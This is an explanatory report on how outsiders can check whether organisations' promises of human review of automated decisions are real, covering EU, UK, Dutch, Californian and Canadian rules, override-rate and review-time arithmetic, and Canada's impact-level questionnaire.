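# Disclosure and audit measures for checking that promised human review is real

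## What a promise of human review claims, and what could show it to be true

Governments, insurers, employers and online platforms use software to score, sort and decide cases about people. Many of them publicly promise human review, meaning that a person examines the software's output before it takes effect, or afterwards if someone objects. Whether the promise is true matters to the people whose cases the software handles. It also matters in law, because data protection rules in Europe and California treat a decision differently when a person has really taken part in it. The risk is nominal review, in which a person formally approves outputs without examining them or without real power to change them.

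Suppose a bank refuses a man's online loan application and, when he rings to ask why, tells him that a member of staff made the decision. Software scored his application, the score fell below a set line, and an employee pressed the button that sent the refusal. The bank's answer may be accurate in that sense, even if nobody reviewed the application. But the bank is making at least five claims: that a person saw his case, had the information to assess it, had the time to do so, had the authority to change the result, and used judgement. Any one of these can be false while the others are true.

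### The five claims

Seeing the case means seeing this man's application, not just others like it. Organisations that handle many cases often have staff check a sample. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, accepts in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that sampling can be practical in areas such as welfare. But staff then look at decisions that have already taken effect, and people outside the sample get no check. A bank that sampled one refusal in ten could say that its staff review refusals, even though no one had reviewed the other nine.

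The employee also needs more information than the score. *Meaningful Human Intervention*, a March 2025 consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), gives the example of an algorithm that flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late. An assessor might notice that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day, but one who sees only clocking-in times will unknowingly repeat the algorithm's mistake. In the authority's view, a decision may still count as solely automated if assessors have no discretion to judge whether other facts are relevant. Assessors must also understand the information they are given. A risk score of 0.5 means little to someone who does not know what went into it or how other people scored.

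Review time is how long a reviewer spends on one case, and it is unrelated to how long the applicant waits. A refusal that arrives after three weeks may have had only twenty seconds of review. How much time is enough depends on the task. The EDPS contrasts checking that a photograph shows a person driving, which is quick, with judging whether it shows an offence. The Dutch draft therefore sets no minimum. It has organisations ask how long assessors usually get, how many cases they handle in a day and whether they have a daily quota, and it suggests going through the process with assessors several times to find out.

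A reviewer may have formal authority to overrule the software but be unable to use it in practice. In another of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' examples, a manager receives an automatic alert about a poor performer and sees at once that it concerns the wrong employee, but nobody has shown the manager how to correct the system. A strict hierarchy or harsh punishment for mistakes can also keep reviewers from using their authority. A reviewer is more exposed to blame for wrongly overruling the software than for wrongly going along with it.

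The last of the five is judgement, which is the hardest to pin down. A reviewer can have the file, the time and the power to say no, and still follow the software because they trust it more than themselves. Psychologists call this automation bias. The Dutch draft describes an interviewer who thinks a candidate lacks leadership qualities, but begins to doubt this when an algorithm has given the candidate a 9. The EDPS argues that if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. It calls this "quasi-automation", a term it borrows from the researcher Ben Wagner.

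Others have divided the promise into similar parts. In 2019 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), summarised official guidance as requiring reviewers to weigh up and interpret a recommendation, not to apply it routinely, and to have the authority and competence to go against it. Sterz and colleagues, whose 2024 work the EDPS builds on, give four conditions for effective oversight: means to intervene, access to information, agency, and what they call fitting intentions, roughly a real wish to protect the people affected.

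It is harder to ask reviewers for fitting intentions than for judgement. The Dutch draft describes a hypothetical insurance intermediary that tells its assessors not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. Those assessors might read every file closely and use all their skill to find reasons for refusal. It would be true that a person reviewed the claim, but the policyholder would be no better off.

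### What the claim is worth in law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The UK adopted the EU's wording, which the ICO's *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling* reproduces. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Because of the word "solely", Article 22 does not cover a decision in which a person was meaningfully involved, as the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens confirmed in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), its announcement of the final Dutch guidance.

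An organisation that can claim real review escapes the restriction, and the organisation itself initially makes that claim. The European guidelines on Article 22 state, in a passage that the Dutch draft quotes, that an organisation cannot avoid the article "by fabricating human involvement" and that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The remaining question is how anyone outside the organisation would know whether the review is real.

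*Humans in the lead* (2026), which the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) produced with the law firm Shoosmiths, distinguishes between human review's role in settling whether a decision was solely automated and its role as a duty in its own right. Where the law allows a solely automated decision, the person affected can often demand human review afterwards. The loan applicant might therefore be promised human review twice, once for the refusal and once for his complaint, and the five claims apply to both promises.

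On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 in the UK text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The article does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Article 22D lets ministers, with Parliament's approval, make regulations declaring that certain kinds of case have or lack meaningful human involvement. Ministers could in principle make a claim of meaningful involvement true in law for a whole class of decisions, whatever the reviewers actually do. The parallel rules for law enforcement bodies, under the heading *Automated individual decision-making*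 (2018), apply the same test when an authority reconsiders a decision.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (DUAA) moved the UK from a general prohibition on automated decision-making, with narrow exceptions, to a more permissive regime with safeguards, as Erskine-Fox describes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. An organisation that acknowledges automating a significant decision can now usually go ahead if it tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. British employers can therefore either acknowledge the automation and apply the safeguards or make the human involvement meaningful, as Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains. This should weaken the temptation to present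 a rubber stamp as a human decision, but it does not remove it, because the safeguards cost money and make challenges more likely.

According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the critical question is whether a human can exercise real influence before the decision is applied, with the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. The question comes from the ICO's work on recruitment with over 30 employers, who often relied on automated tools alone, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*. On 31 March 2026 the ICO began consulting on its fuller interpretation of Article 22A, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). In *AI and recruitment*, Edwin Coe expected a final version later that year, followed by a statutory code of practice.

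Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) summarises the four parts of the final Dutch guidance, dated 23 July 2025. Assessors must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm leaves out. Screens must present data in context and guard against automation bias. The process must give assessors manageable workloads and real authority to override. Governance covers written policy, training and monitoring, with override rates among the metrics. The summary words these as obligations, but the Dutch authority calls the document practical help. Of the tests now in use, the guidance comes closest to covering all five claims.

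California's privacy rules impose duties on businesses that use "automated decisionmaking technology" for significant decisions. They define this as technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the output to decide without human involvement. Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the three requirements for human involvement: the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, must review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. A business that meets these requirements is not using the regulated technology and so avoids the duties, as National Law Review points out. The board of the California Privacy Protection Agency approved the rules on 24 July 2025, and Lowenstein Sandler expected them to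 take effect from 1 January 2026 (*Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope*).

Neither Article 22A nor the Californian definition mentions time. A regulator who finds reviewers clearing a case every ten seconds would have to argue that nobody can "analyze" anything in ten seconds, or that involvement so brief is not "meaningful". Both arguments look strong at ten seconds but much less certain at two minutes, where a dispute is more likely to arise.

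The EDPS defines oversight by its results, whereas the British, Dutch and Californian tests concern what the reviewer could do and did. It defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions, rather than a formality or symbolic gesture, and "effective" oversight as involvement with a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm or promoting fairness. It says it does not intend to interpret the law. Under these definitions, a conscientious reviewer who doesn't improve the decisions has not provided meaningful oversight. This can happen because people have biases of their own, as the Dutch authority also concedes. The EDPS standard is more demanding than what the bank promised its applicant, but it is easier to check in one respect, because an auditor can compare error rates with and without reviewers and doesn't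 need to know what the reviewers were thinking.

### Six kinds of evidence

A check on the promise can yield six kinds of evidence, and they bear on different claims.

| Kind of evidence | What it consists of | What it could in principle confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Job descriptions, review manuals, legal duties to involve a person above a set level of impact | Authority on paper, and any time allowance that the organisation has fixed |
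| Register entries | An organisation's entry in an algorithm register, a public list of its automated systems with standard fields for each | That the organisation has committed itself to a review step, and at what stage; none of the five claims for a given case |
| Published figures | Override rates (the share of reviewed outputs that reviewers change or reject), review times, staff numbers | Time, on average, and that reviewers use their authority at least sometimes |
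| Inspection findings | What an outsider learns by watching reviewers, reading their screens and sampling their logs | Information, time and working authority, and that a person opened the sampled cases |
| Compelled records | Logs, instructions and emails that an organisation hands over because a court or an information law obliges it to | That a person opened a particular case, when and for how long, and what managers told reviewers about overriding |
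| Tests of reviewers | Results from seeded cases, which contain a known error and sit unannounced in a reviewer's queue | Judgement, in the form of a catch rate: the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct |

For the man with the loan, the records of his own case matter most. The other kinds of evidence mostly describe a system or an average, and reviews could average six minutes even if his took ten seconds. A log can show that his file was open on someone's screen for six minutes, but not whether that person was reading it.

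Reviewers' judgement has to be tested because their agreement with the software doesn't show whether they used any. Suppose the bank's software is right in 98 cases out of 100. A careful employee approves those 98, and so does a colleague who approves everything unread. Their work differs only in the other two cases, and nobody knows beforehand which two those are. A seeded case solves this problem because whoever planted the error knows the right answer. In its draft, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests recurring tests of this kind, which it calls mystery shopping. It also suggests having assessors decide some cases before they see the algorithm's output, then comparing their decisions with that output. Either way, the result applies only to the errors in the test, which may be easier to spot than the software's real errors.

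Gathering evidence about human review can also make that evidence less reliable. The Dutch authority warns that monitoring may make assessors less willing to question an algorithm openly. If reviewers believe that each override will count against them, the record of overrides will understate their doubts.

Much of this material, if it exists, would be in the organisation's own files. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, includes documented roles, a maximum workload per shift, a record of every override, error-detection rates, samples of decision logs, independent audits, and tests that plant anomalies and record operators' accuracy and speed. An institution that met every item could answer most questions about its reviewers. But under the checklist the metrics go to management, and no item covers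 publishing them. Laux, whose 2023 proposals the EDPS sets out in its earlier paper, would have institutions tell the public whether their oversight is genuine or symbolic, how it works, and how it performed in empirical tests. An institution with nominal review is unlikely to call it symbolic, so outsiders would need to rely on the test results.

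## What override rates, review times and staffing figures can prove

An organisation that promises human review can most easily produce three figures to support the claim: how often reviewers change the software's output (the override rate), how long they spend on a case, and how many reviewers it employs. Its case-handling and payroll systems probably hold all three already. The override rate is an unreliable measure of how carefully reviewers work, although people tend to think a low rate suggests that they approve output without checking it and a higher one suggests care.

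### One override rate, very different reviewers

Reviewers change an output in two situations. Either the software was wrong and they noticed, or the software was right and they changed it anyway. Write e for the system's error rate, h for the reviewers' catch rate, and f for the share of correct outputs that they wrongly change. A fraction e of the outputs is wrong, and reviewers change h of those. The remaining 1 − e is right, and reviewers change f of those. The override rate o is therefore:

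o = e·h + (1 − e)·f

An organisation that publishes only o has given its readers one equation with three unknowns.

Suppose a benefits office uses software that gets 5% of cases wrong, and two reviewers, Maria and Tom, each check 10,000 cases. Maria catches 80% of the errors and wrongly changes 1% of the correct outputs, while Tom catches 10% and wrongly changes 4.7%.

| | Maria | Tom |
|---|---|---|
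| Wrong outputs from the software | 500 | 500 |
| Errors corrected | 400 | 50 |
| Correct outputs wrongly changed | 95 | 447 |
| Total overrides | 495 | 497 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 195 | 897 |

Maria and Tom each override about 5% of decisions. Maria corrects more than half of the wrong decisions, while Tom changes so many correct decisions to wrong ones that the office would make fewer errors without his review.

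A low override rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose the reviewers never change a correct output, so that f is zero, and the office reports an override rate of 0.5%, or 50 corrections in 10,000 cases. If the software errs 0.5% of the time, the reviewers have caught every error. If it errs 5% of the time, they have caught one error in ten and left 450 wrong decisions uncorrected.

Regulators have nonetheless treated constant agreement as a warning sign. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the UK regulator wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. The law might class their decisions as solely automated. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, objects that such guidance in effect demands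 regular disagreement, although substantial evidence shows that people tend to override algorithms in harmful ways. The objection fits Tom very well. It is less fair to the 2019 wording, which would not flag a reviewer who routinely agrees with accurate software and can show how she checked it.

Green also describes the opposite mistake, in which developers and managers of risk-assessment tools, such as those that score criminal defendants, cite overrides as evidence that the algorithm has not replaced human judgement. They could cite Tom's 497 overrides as easily as Maria's 495. Green argues that if an algorithm is so poor that it needs frequent correction, it should be improved or dropped. A high override rate may therefore be a sign that good reviewers are correcting software that should not have been bought.

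Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to override it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) argues that a regulator can verify this ability no better than a client can, but an override rate above zero is at least some evidence of it if the overrides took effect. Such overrides show that somebody was able to overrule the system on those occasions, though perhaps only one senior reviewer was.

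### Making the rate readable

An outsider can learn much more from the override rate if they also know the machine's error rate. Each override corrects at most one error, so the share of errors that reviewers catch cannot exceed the override rate divided by the error rate. With an override rate of 0.5% and an error rate of 5%, reviewers catch at most 10% of errors. For this reason, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. In the paper's words, an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says".

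Somebody other than the reviewers has to measure the error rate, because the reviewers' corrections count only the errors they found. The obvious method is to draw a random sample of outputs from before review and have other people decide those cases afresh. In the benefits office, a sample of 400 would contain about 20 errors and put the true rate between roughly 3% and 7%. That is imprecise but often good enough. If the office reported overriding 0.5% of outputs, its reviewers could be catching at most about a sixth of the errors, even if the true rate were only 3%.

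Confirming a very low error rate takes a large sample. If the true error rate is q, the chance that n independent cases are all free of errors is (1 − q) to the power n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/q. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on reviewing AI-drafted work, recommends about that many clean audits before anyone claims that a kind of task needs no review. In its own trial, 140 clean briefs put the error rate below 2.1% with 95% confidence, but the paper calls even that bound generous because the briefs came from only 20 sets of source material. If an office says its override rate is 0.5% because its software errs no more often than that, it would need about 600 audited cases without an error to support the claim.

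Auditors should decide each case before they see the software's answer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* treats a person's independence from a machine as something that wears away with exposure. An auditor who first sees what the reviewer saw may well miss the same errors.

An outsider also needs to know p, the share of overrides that were right. Together with the override rate o and the error rate e, it gives the remaining terms in the original equation. The catch rate is p·o/e, and the share of correct outputs wrongly changed is (1 − p)·o/(1 − e). For Maria p is 81% and for Tom it is 10%, so checking a hundred overrides from each would be enough to tell them apart.

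Researchers often describe these two quantities using signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to spotting inaccurate and unfair outputs, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to monitoring AI systems more generally. The theory distinguishes between how well someone can tell wrong outputs from right ones and how readily they call an output wrong. A reviewer can raise the catch rate just by objecting more often.

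A report that gives only the catch rate can hide a rise in total mistakes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) provides an example, although its overseers are language models and not people. Showing them a detailed record of how the work was done cut the share of flawed items they missed from 1.4% to zero, but raised the share of correct items they flagged from 39% to 60%. In 1,000 items, half of them flawed, total mistakes rose from 202 to 300. By the paper's calculation, the change is worthwhile only if a missed error does about fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm.

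When an organisation buys better software and keeps the same reviewers, their review can start to add more errors than it removes. This happens when e·h is less than (1 − e)·f. Suppose Maria's office installs a system that errs 0.5% of the time, and her habits stay the same. In 10,000 cases she now corrects 40 of the 50 errors and spoils about 100 correct decisions, so the office ends up with about 110 wrong decisions instead of 50. The office should still keep her if her corrections save people from losing their homes and her mistakes only delay a letter by a day. But she would fail the EDPS's test of whether oversight improves decisions if the test simply counted errors.

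A reviewer's catch rate would probably change if the software changed. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) tested how well people notice when face recognition software has wrongly matched two different people. Even untrained reviewers significantly reduced these errors. But at the strictest setting, where the software wrongly matches one pair in 100,000, their detection rate was less than half what it was at looser settings. A likely explanation is that only the closest lookalikes get past a strict setting. Detection also varied between algorithms of comparable accuracy, so a catch rate measured on last year's version of a system is weak evidence about this year's.

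Measuring an error rate assumes that cases have right answers. Many do, such as whether a claimant's income was below a limit. But a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, adds that the recorded outcomes used to judge decisions may themselves come from earlier discriminatory judgements. In such cases an auditor can still check whether a decision followed the bank's own rules on the facts in the file. This is a narrower test than checking whether the decision was right, so anyone who publishes an error rate should say which test they used.

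### What counts as an override, and out of how many

Two organisations with identical reviewers can publish very different override rates because they count differently. Suppose a lender's software refuses 100,000 applications a year, 5,000 of the refused applicants ask for a review, and reviewers change the result for 500 of them. The override rate is 10% of reviewed cases, or 0.5% of all refusals. If 300 of the 500 had sent in new payslips, a strict count would leave those cases out, because the software had not misjudged the information it was given. The rates would then be 4% and 0.2%.

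All four percentages are accurate. A lender that wanted to look vigilant would choose 10%, while one that wanted to advertise its software would choose 0.2%. The rate also depends on smaller choices, because the word "override" leaves unclear whether to count cases in which a reviewer cuts a loan from £8,000 to £7,900, corrects the stated reason for a refusal but leaves the refusal in place, or sends the file back to be scored again.

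The right error rate for the formula also depends on which cases are reviewed. People who ask for a review often have some reason to think the decision was wrong, so the software's error rate is likely to be higher among those 5,000 cases than among the 95,000 that nobody questioned. The formula therefore cannot combine an error estimate from all refusals with an override rate from appeals. For the same reason, a respectable 10% override rate on appeal is no evidence about the refusals that no person saw.

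Ahn asks that fairness reports state the numerator and denominator, the period covered, the confidence interval and how the sample was chosen. Including the same details in reports on overrides would fix most of these problems. It would also help if the reports showed in which direction reviewers changed decisions, and for whom, because a single rate would combine releases and detentions that went against the algorithm's advice. Green cites research in which judges overrode risk scores in punitive and racially biased ways, and proposes that agencies track overrides for racial disparities.

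### Time per case

Staffing figures can be used to calculate the average time available for each case, without access to the reviewers. Suppose a platform says that a person reviews each of the 40,000 cases its software decides every day, and that it employs 20 reviewers. If each reviewer has six hours a day for reviewing, the team has 120 hours in total, or 10.8 seconds per case.

This is a generous upper limit, since it leaves no time for opening files, taking breaks or asking a colleague. Ten seconds may be enough for a simple visual check, but nobody can read a four-page statement and compare it with a medical report in that time. The EDPS notes that social media moderators often have only seconds to judge whether flagged material is harmful, so a figure like this is plausible.

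The calculation can also start from the time a proper review takes. If that is two minutes, 432,000 seconds are enough for only 3,600 cases, so at least 91% of the 40,000 cannot have been properly reviewed. This requires an agreed minimum review time, which the organisation will probably dispute. But it would have to argue for a specific number, and a claimant's lawyer could ask it to show someone reviewing a case that fast.

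A staffing figure shows the most review that could have happened, but it cannot prove that any did, however many reviewers the platform hires. With 200 people, the limit rises to 108 seconds a case, but those people may spend half the day on another queue, or approve every case in the morning and then do something else. The headcount may also include trainers, managers and part-time staff.

A published headcount also goes out of date quickly when the software's output grows faster than the team. If the platform's 40,000 daily cases became 80,000, its 20 reviewers would have 5.4 seconds for each, even though the headcount had not changed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) says that in AI research, automated researchers can produce more experiments, code and decisions needing review in a given time than people do, and it proposes tracking the demand for oversight together with the capacity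 for it.

Recorded review times are closer to a record of what reviewers did, but they are still poor evidence when an organisation publishes only the average. Suppose a hiring manager spends ten minutes reading each of 100 high-scoring applications and two seconds rejecting each of 900 low-scoring ones. The average is about 62 seconds, which suggests a quick but genuine look at every application, even though 90% of them got only two seconds.

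Those numbers are invented, but the ICO has found the same pattern in practice. Within a single recruitment process, a manager might weigh a successful candidate's score, profile and answers, while another candidate was rejected at the click of a button because of a low score. The ICO regards that rejection as solely automated. According to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*, the regulator's draft guidance requires a human assessment for every decision an organisation makes about a person, and does not accept spot checks as a substitute. Average figures therefore cannot show that an organisation met this requirement in every case.

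Reporting the median review time would have exposed the hiring manager, whose median was two seconds, but it would not expose a manager who skipped 40% of the files and read the rest properly. A more useful figure is the share of cases closed in less than a stated time, reported separately for acceptances and refusals. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests comparing the median review time with the time available for the decision, and watching how many cases are waiting. A long queue and a falling review time together suggest that reviewers are hurrying.

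Even a long review may miss an error if the reviewer doesn't look at the evidence that exposes it. *Counting the Bandages* describes trials in which all 20 reviews that looked up a line exposing a wrong figure corrected it, and all 16 errors that got through came from reviews that never looked at such a line. If the same holds in a benefits office, a log of which documents the reviewer opened would be more useful than a record of review time.

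### Who has proposed publishing such figures

In 2022 the Biden White House issued the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a set of non-binding principles now available only as archived material. It proposed that organisations using automated systems regularly publish the number and type of requests for human consideration they received, how many people had to ask again, and the mean and maximum waiting times. In sensitive areas such as health and criminal justice, they would also publish information on training and governance. The Blueprint also called for public reporting on whether the human fallback was effective, but did not specify how to measure this.

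The Blueprint called for reporting waiting times but not review times, so an agency could have improved its figures by reviewing less carefully. The count of repeated requests is a more promising measure, because someone who asks twice may not have had a real answer the first time.

Green would require evidence before an agency starts using an algorithm. None of the 41 policies surveyed in Green's article required anyone to test beforehand how people and the algorithm work together. The agency would have to show that the algorithm is accurate and that people can oversee it. Developers would run experiments with laypeople, then with the officials who would use the tool. The agency would publish a written justification and could not use the algorithm until the public or an elected body had approved the justification. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the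 council's approval for surveillance technology.

This would yield estimates of e, h and f before the first real decision, which is more than an override rate can provide. But officials may behave differently in a laboratory. Green accepts that judges' use of algorithms changes over time and depends on local arrangements, and therefore proposes that agencies keep collecting data on overrides after adoption.

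Ahn notes that declaring human oversight does not prove it exists. The paper lists what one must verify instead: how often reviewers reject or correct outputs and why, how much time they take, what training they have, how they handle exceptions, and what feedback they get about bias. Ahn warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean desirable oversight, and would combine the figures with a close reading of individual cases. The paper is a conceptual study and reports no data from any organisation that has tried this. The list also omits the system's error rate, which Ahn discusses separately under fairness, so anyone using the list to judge reviewers would have to add it.

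### Can organisations game the figures?

The usual objection to all such proposals is that people will improve the published figures without making applicants any better off. If a regulator disapproves of low override rates, managers may set an override quota, and reviewers will meet it by changing whatever is easiest to change. If it disapproves of short review times, reviewers may leave a file open on the screen while doing something else.

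Override quotas are only a prediction in this report, but there is good evidence that targets and fear of scrutiny distort review. In Poland, where a profiling algorithm sorted job seekers between 2014 and 2019, the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above, so the override rate partly reflected what managers would tolerate. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised debts against welfare recipients automatically, performance targets rewarded the number of debt notices issued, and many employees processed notices without proper review. In both cases the pressure was towards too few overrides, so a regulator worried about gaming should look for suppressed overrides at least as hard as for quotas.

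The best reply to the objection is to read several measures together, because gaming one tends to worsen another. Reviewers who fill a quota by changing correct outputs will lower the share of overrides that turn out to be right. Leaving cases open on idle screens lengthens review times but doesn't raise the catch rate on seeded cases. Inflated times may also require more hours than the staff have. A platform that claimed an average of two minutes on 40,000 cases a day would need about 1,333 hours of work, but its 20 reviewers have 120 between them. *Beyond Accuracy* likewise recommends tracking false alarms on work known to be good, since a single number can't distinguish a calibrated overseer from a "merely trigger-happy" one.

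*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) holds that overriding should not harm a reviewer's career where managers measure throughput. Some agencies instead make overriding harder by requiring a written justification and a supervisor's approval each time, a practice that Green mentions as needing evaluation. This gives a reviewer with a full queue a reason to agree that is unrelated to the case. Requiring a short reason for agreeing as well would remove some of that pressure, but each case would take longer and reviewers would soon copy and paste many of their reasons.

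Combining measures works only if someone outside the reviewing team produces at least some of them. An organisation that chooses its own audit sample, grades its own overrides and counts its own staff can make all the measures agree with one another.

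## Human intervention required by level of impact: Canada's directive and similar rules

Before an automated system handles its first case, a government can decide whether a person must make the final decision, based on how much harm the system could do. Canada's federal government does this through its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, an internal rule that applies to departments but not to private companies. The directive took effect on 1 April 2019, and departments had until 1 April 2020 to comply, according to AGORA's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada)*. The government amended it in 2021, in 2023 and on 24 June 2025, according to the timeline in the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

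### Which decisions the directive covers

Canada's directive applies to about 97 federal institutions, according to the *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the central agency that oversees compliance. The directive covers administrative decisions, meaning those that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as decisions on benefits, permits, entry to Canada and jobs in the public service.

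The directive applies when an official takes the final decision, as long as a system gives that official a score, a recommendation or even a summary of the applicant's file. A Canadian department therefore cannot avoid the directive by exaggerating what its staff do, in the way a European bank could avoid Article 22 of the GDPR.

The directive has some wide gaps, however. The Canada Revenue Agency, which assesses most people's taxes, is outside it because of the agency's founding statute. The Canadian Armed Forces and national security systems are also outside it, although the Secretariat encourages departments to apply as much of the directive to those systems as they safely can. Software that only applies a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18, does not count as replacing anyone's judgement. A department that cannot meet a requirement can also ask a government review board for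 an exception.

The directive does not cover systems that a department developed or bought before April 2020 unless the department significantly modifies them. Significant modifications include upgrading the software's analytical capabilities and using it on a new group of people. Routine maintenance does not count, nor does retraining that leaves the capabilities largely unchanged. The Secretariat's examples all concern the software and how a department uses it, so halving the staff who check an old system's outputs would probably not bring the system under the directive, even though the cut might make their review nominal.

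### How the questionnaire sets the level

For each system in scope, the department fills in an algorithmic impact assessment (AIA), a questionnaire that scores the system's possible effects. As of May 2026, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation (what the department is doing to reduce the risk). The risk questions add up to a raw impact score of up to 169 points.

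| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |

The mitigation questions carry at most 77 points: 10 for consulting people and 67 for measures such as checks on data quality, audit trails, privacy safeguards and a way to challenge decisions. Write R for the raw impact score and M for the mitigation score. The current score S, which fixes the level, is then:

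S = R if M is below 80% of 77, and S = 0.85 × R if M is 80% of 77 or more.

S as a percentage of 169 determines a system's impact level. Level I (little to no impact) is 25% or less, level II (moderate) is 26% to 50%, level III (high) is 51% to 75%, and level IV (very high) is above 75%.

The directive's 2023 text let software decide alone at levels I and II and required a human final decision at levels III and IV. The line between levels II and III falls between 50% and 51%, and a system can cross it for reasons unrelated to the people it affects. Suppose a department's software for assessing disability grant applications has a raw score of 88 points, or 52%. That puts it at level III, so a person must make every final decision. The team then documents its data checks, sets up an audit trail and consults widely, which earns it 62 of the 77 mitigation points, just over the 61.6 needed for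 a deduction. The score drops to 74.8 points, or 44%, which puts the system at level II, and the software may now refuse an applicant without anyone looking at the case.

With 61 mitigation points, the same system would have stayed at 52%. So one mitigation point, perhaps from an extra consultation, can determine whether thousands of applicants get a human decision. The deduction removes the requirement for a human decision from any system with a raw score between 51% and about 59%, roughly a third of the level III range. It can also move a system with a raw score between 76% and about 88% from level IV to level III, where it would still need a human decision-maker but would get less outside scrutiny.

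There is a reasonable case for rewarding departments that take precautions, because an applicant is better off if she can see why the software refused her and can challenge the refusal. But an appeal route helps only the applicants who use it, and somebody has to read an audit trail for it to be useful. Neither replaces having a person look at the case before the refusal goes out, which the department no longer has to do.

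Questions about data carry more points than questions about impact on people. A system with the worst possible score on both impact and type of decision, and zero on everything else, would have 60 points, or 36%, which is well inside level II. A real system would score some points in the other four areas, but it would need at least 27 there to reach level III. Two systems that could do equally serious harm may therefore be assigned different levels because one uses more sensitive data.

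The Secretariat also tells teams that don't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't vouch for, but it lowers the score on risk questions. A team that knows little about its system's effects will therefore get a lower impact level than one that has investigated them. The damage should be limited, because departments complete the AIA at the start of design and again just before launch, when they ought to know more. They publish the second version on the Open Government Portal, the federal site for public data and documents.

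Only a new AIA can lower a system's impact level, even after the department has carried out the safeguards that level requires. Departments must also revisit the AIA on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

### What each level requires

The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* set these requirements:

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
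|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Software may decide alone | Software may decide alone | A person, with specific points of human intervention along the way | Same as level III |
| Peer review by qualified experts | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Staff training | None | Documentation on the system | Documentation and completed courses | Documentation, recurring courses and a way to verify completion |
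| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head, the department's most senior official | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Departments had to publish the AIA at every level. For peer review, they could publish the full report or a plain-language summary, or publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

A department could easily have met the human-decision rule with nominal review. On a literal reading, the bank employee who pressed a button to send out a refusal would have made the final decision. Of the five claims in a promise of human review, the 2023 text directly addressed only authority, by reserving the final decision for a person. The training requirements would help reviewers understand what they are looking at. But the text set no minimum review time, did not require the reviewer to open the file, and included no test of whether anyone exercised judgement.

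At levels I and II the directive gives even less support to a promise of human review, because it does not require such review. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada, the federal immigration department, has published AIAs that put several of its systems at level II. The directive's rule on human decisions does not apply to those systems, so the department could quietly reduce its officers' role without breaking that rule. If the department says that officers decide those cases, that may well be true, and other law may require it.

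### What the 2025 amendment changed

The 2025 amendment came out of the directive's fourth review. *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) shows the Secretariat's proposed wording from November 2024 next to the existing text. The proposals kept the division between levels II and III but described human review more fully. At levels III and IV, people would check the system's decisions or recommendations "for accuracy and appropriateness" and could override them. At levels I and II, the system could still decide alone, but people would take part in quality assurance and could override it. Staff would need training at every level.

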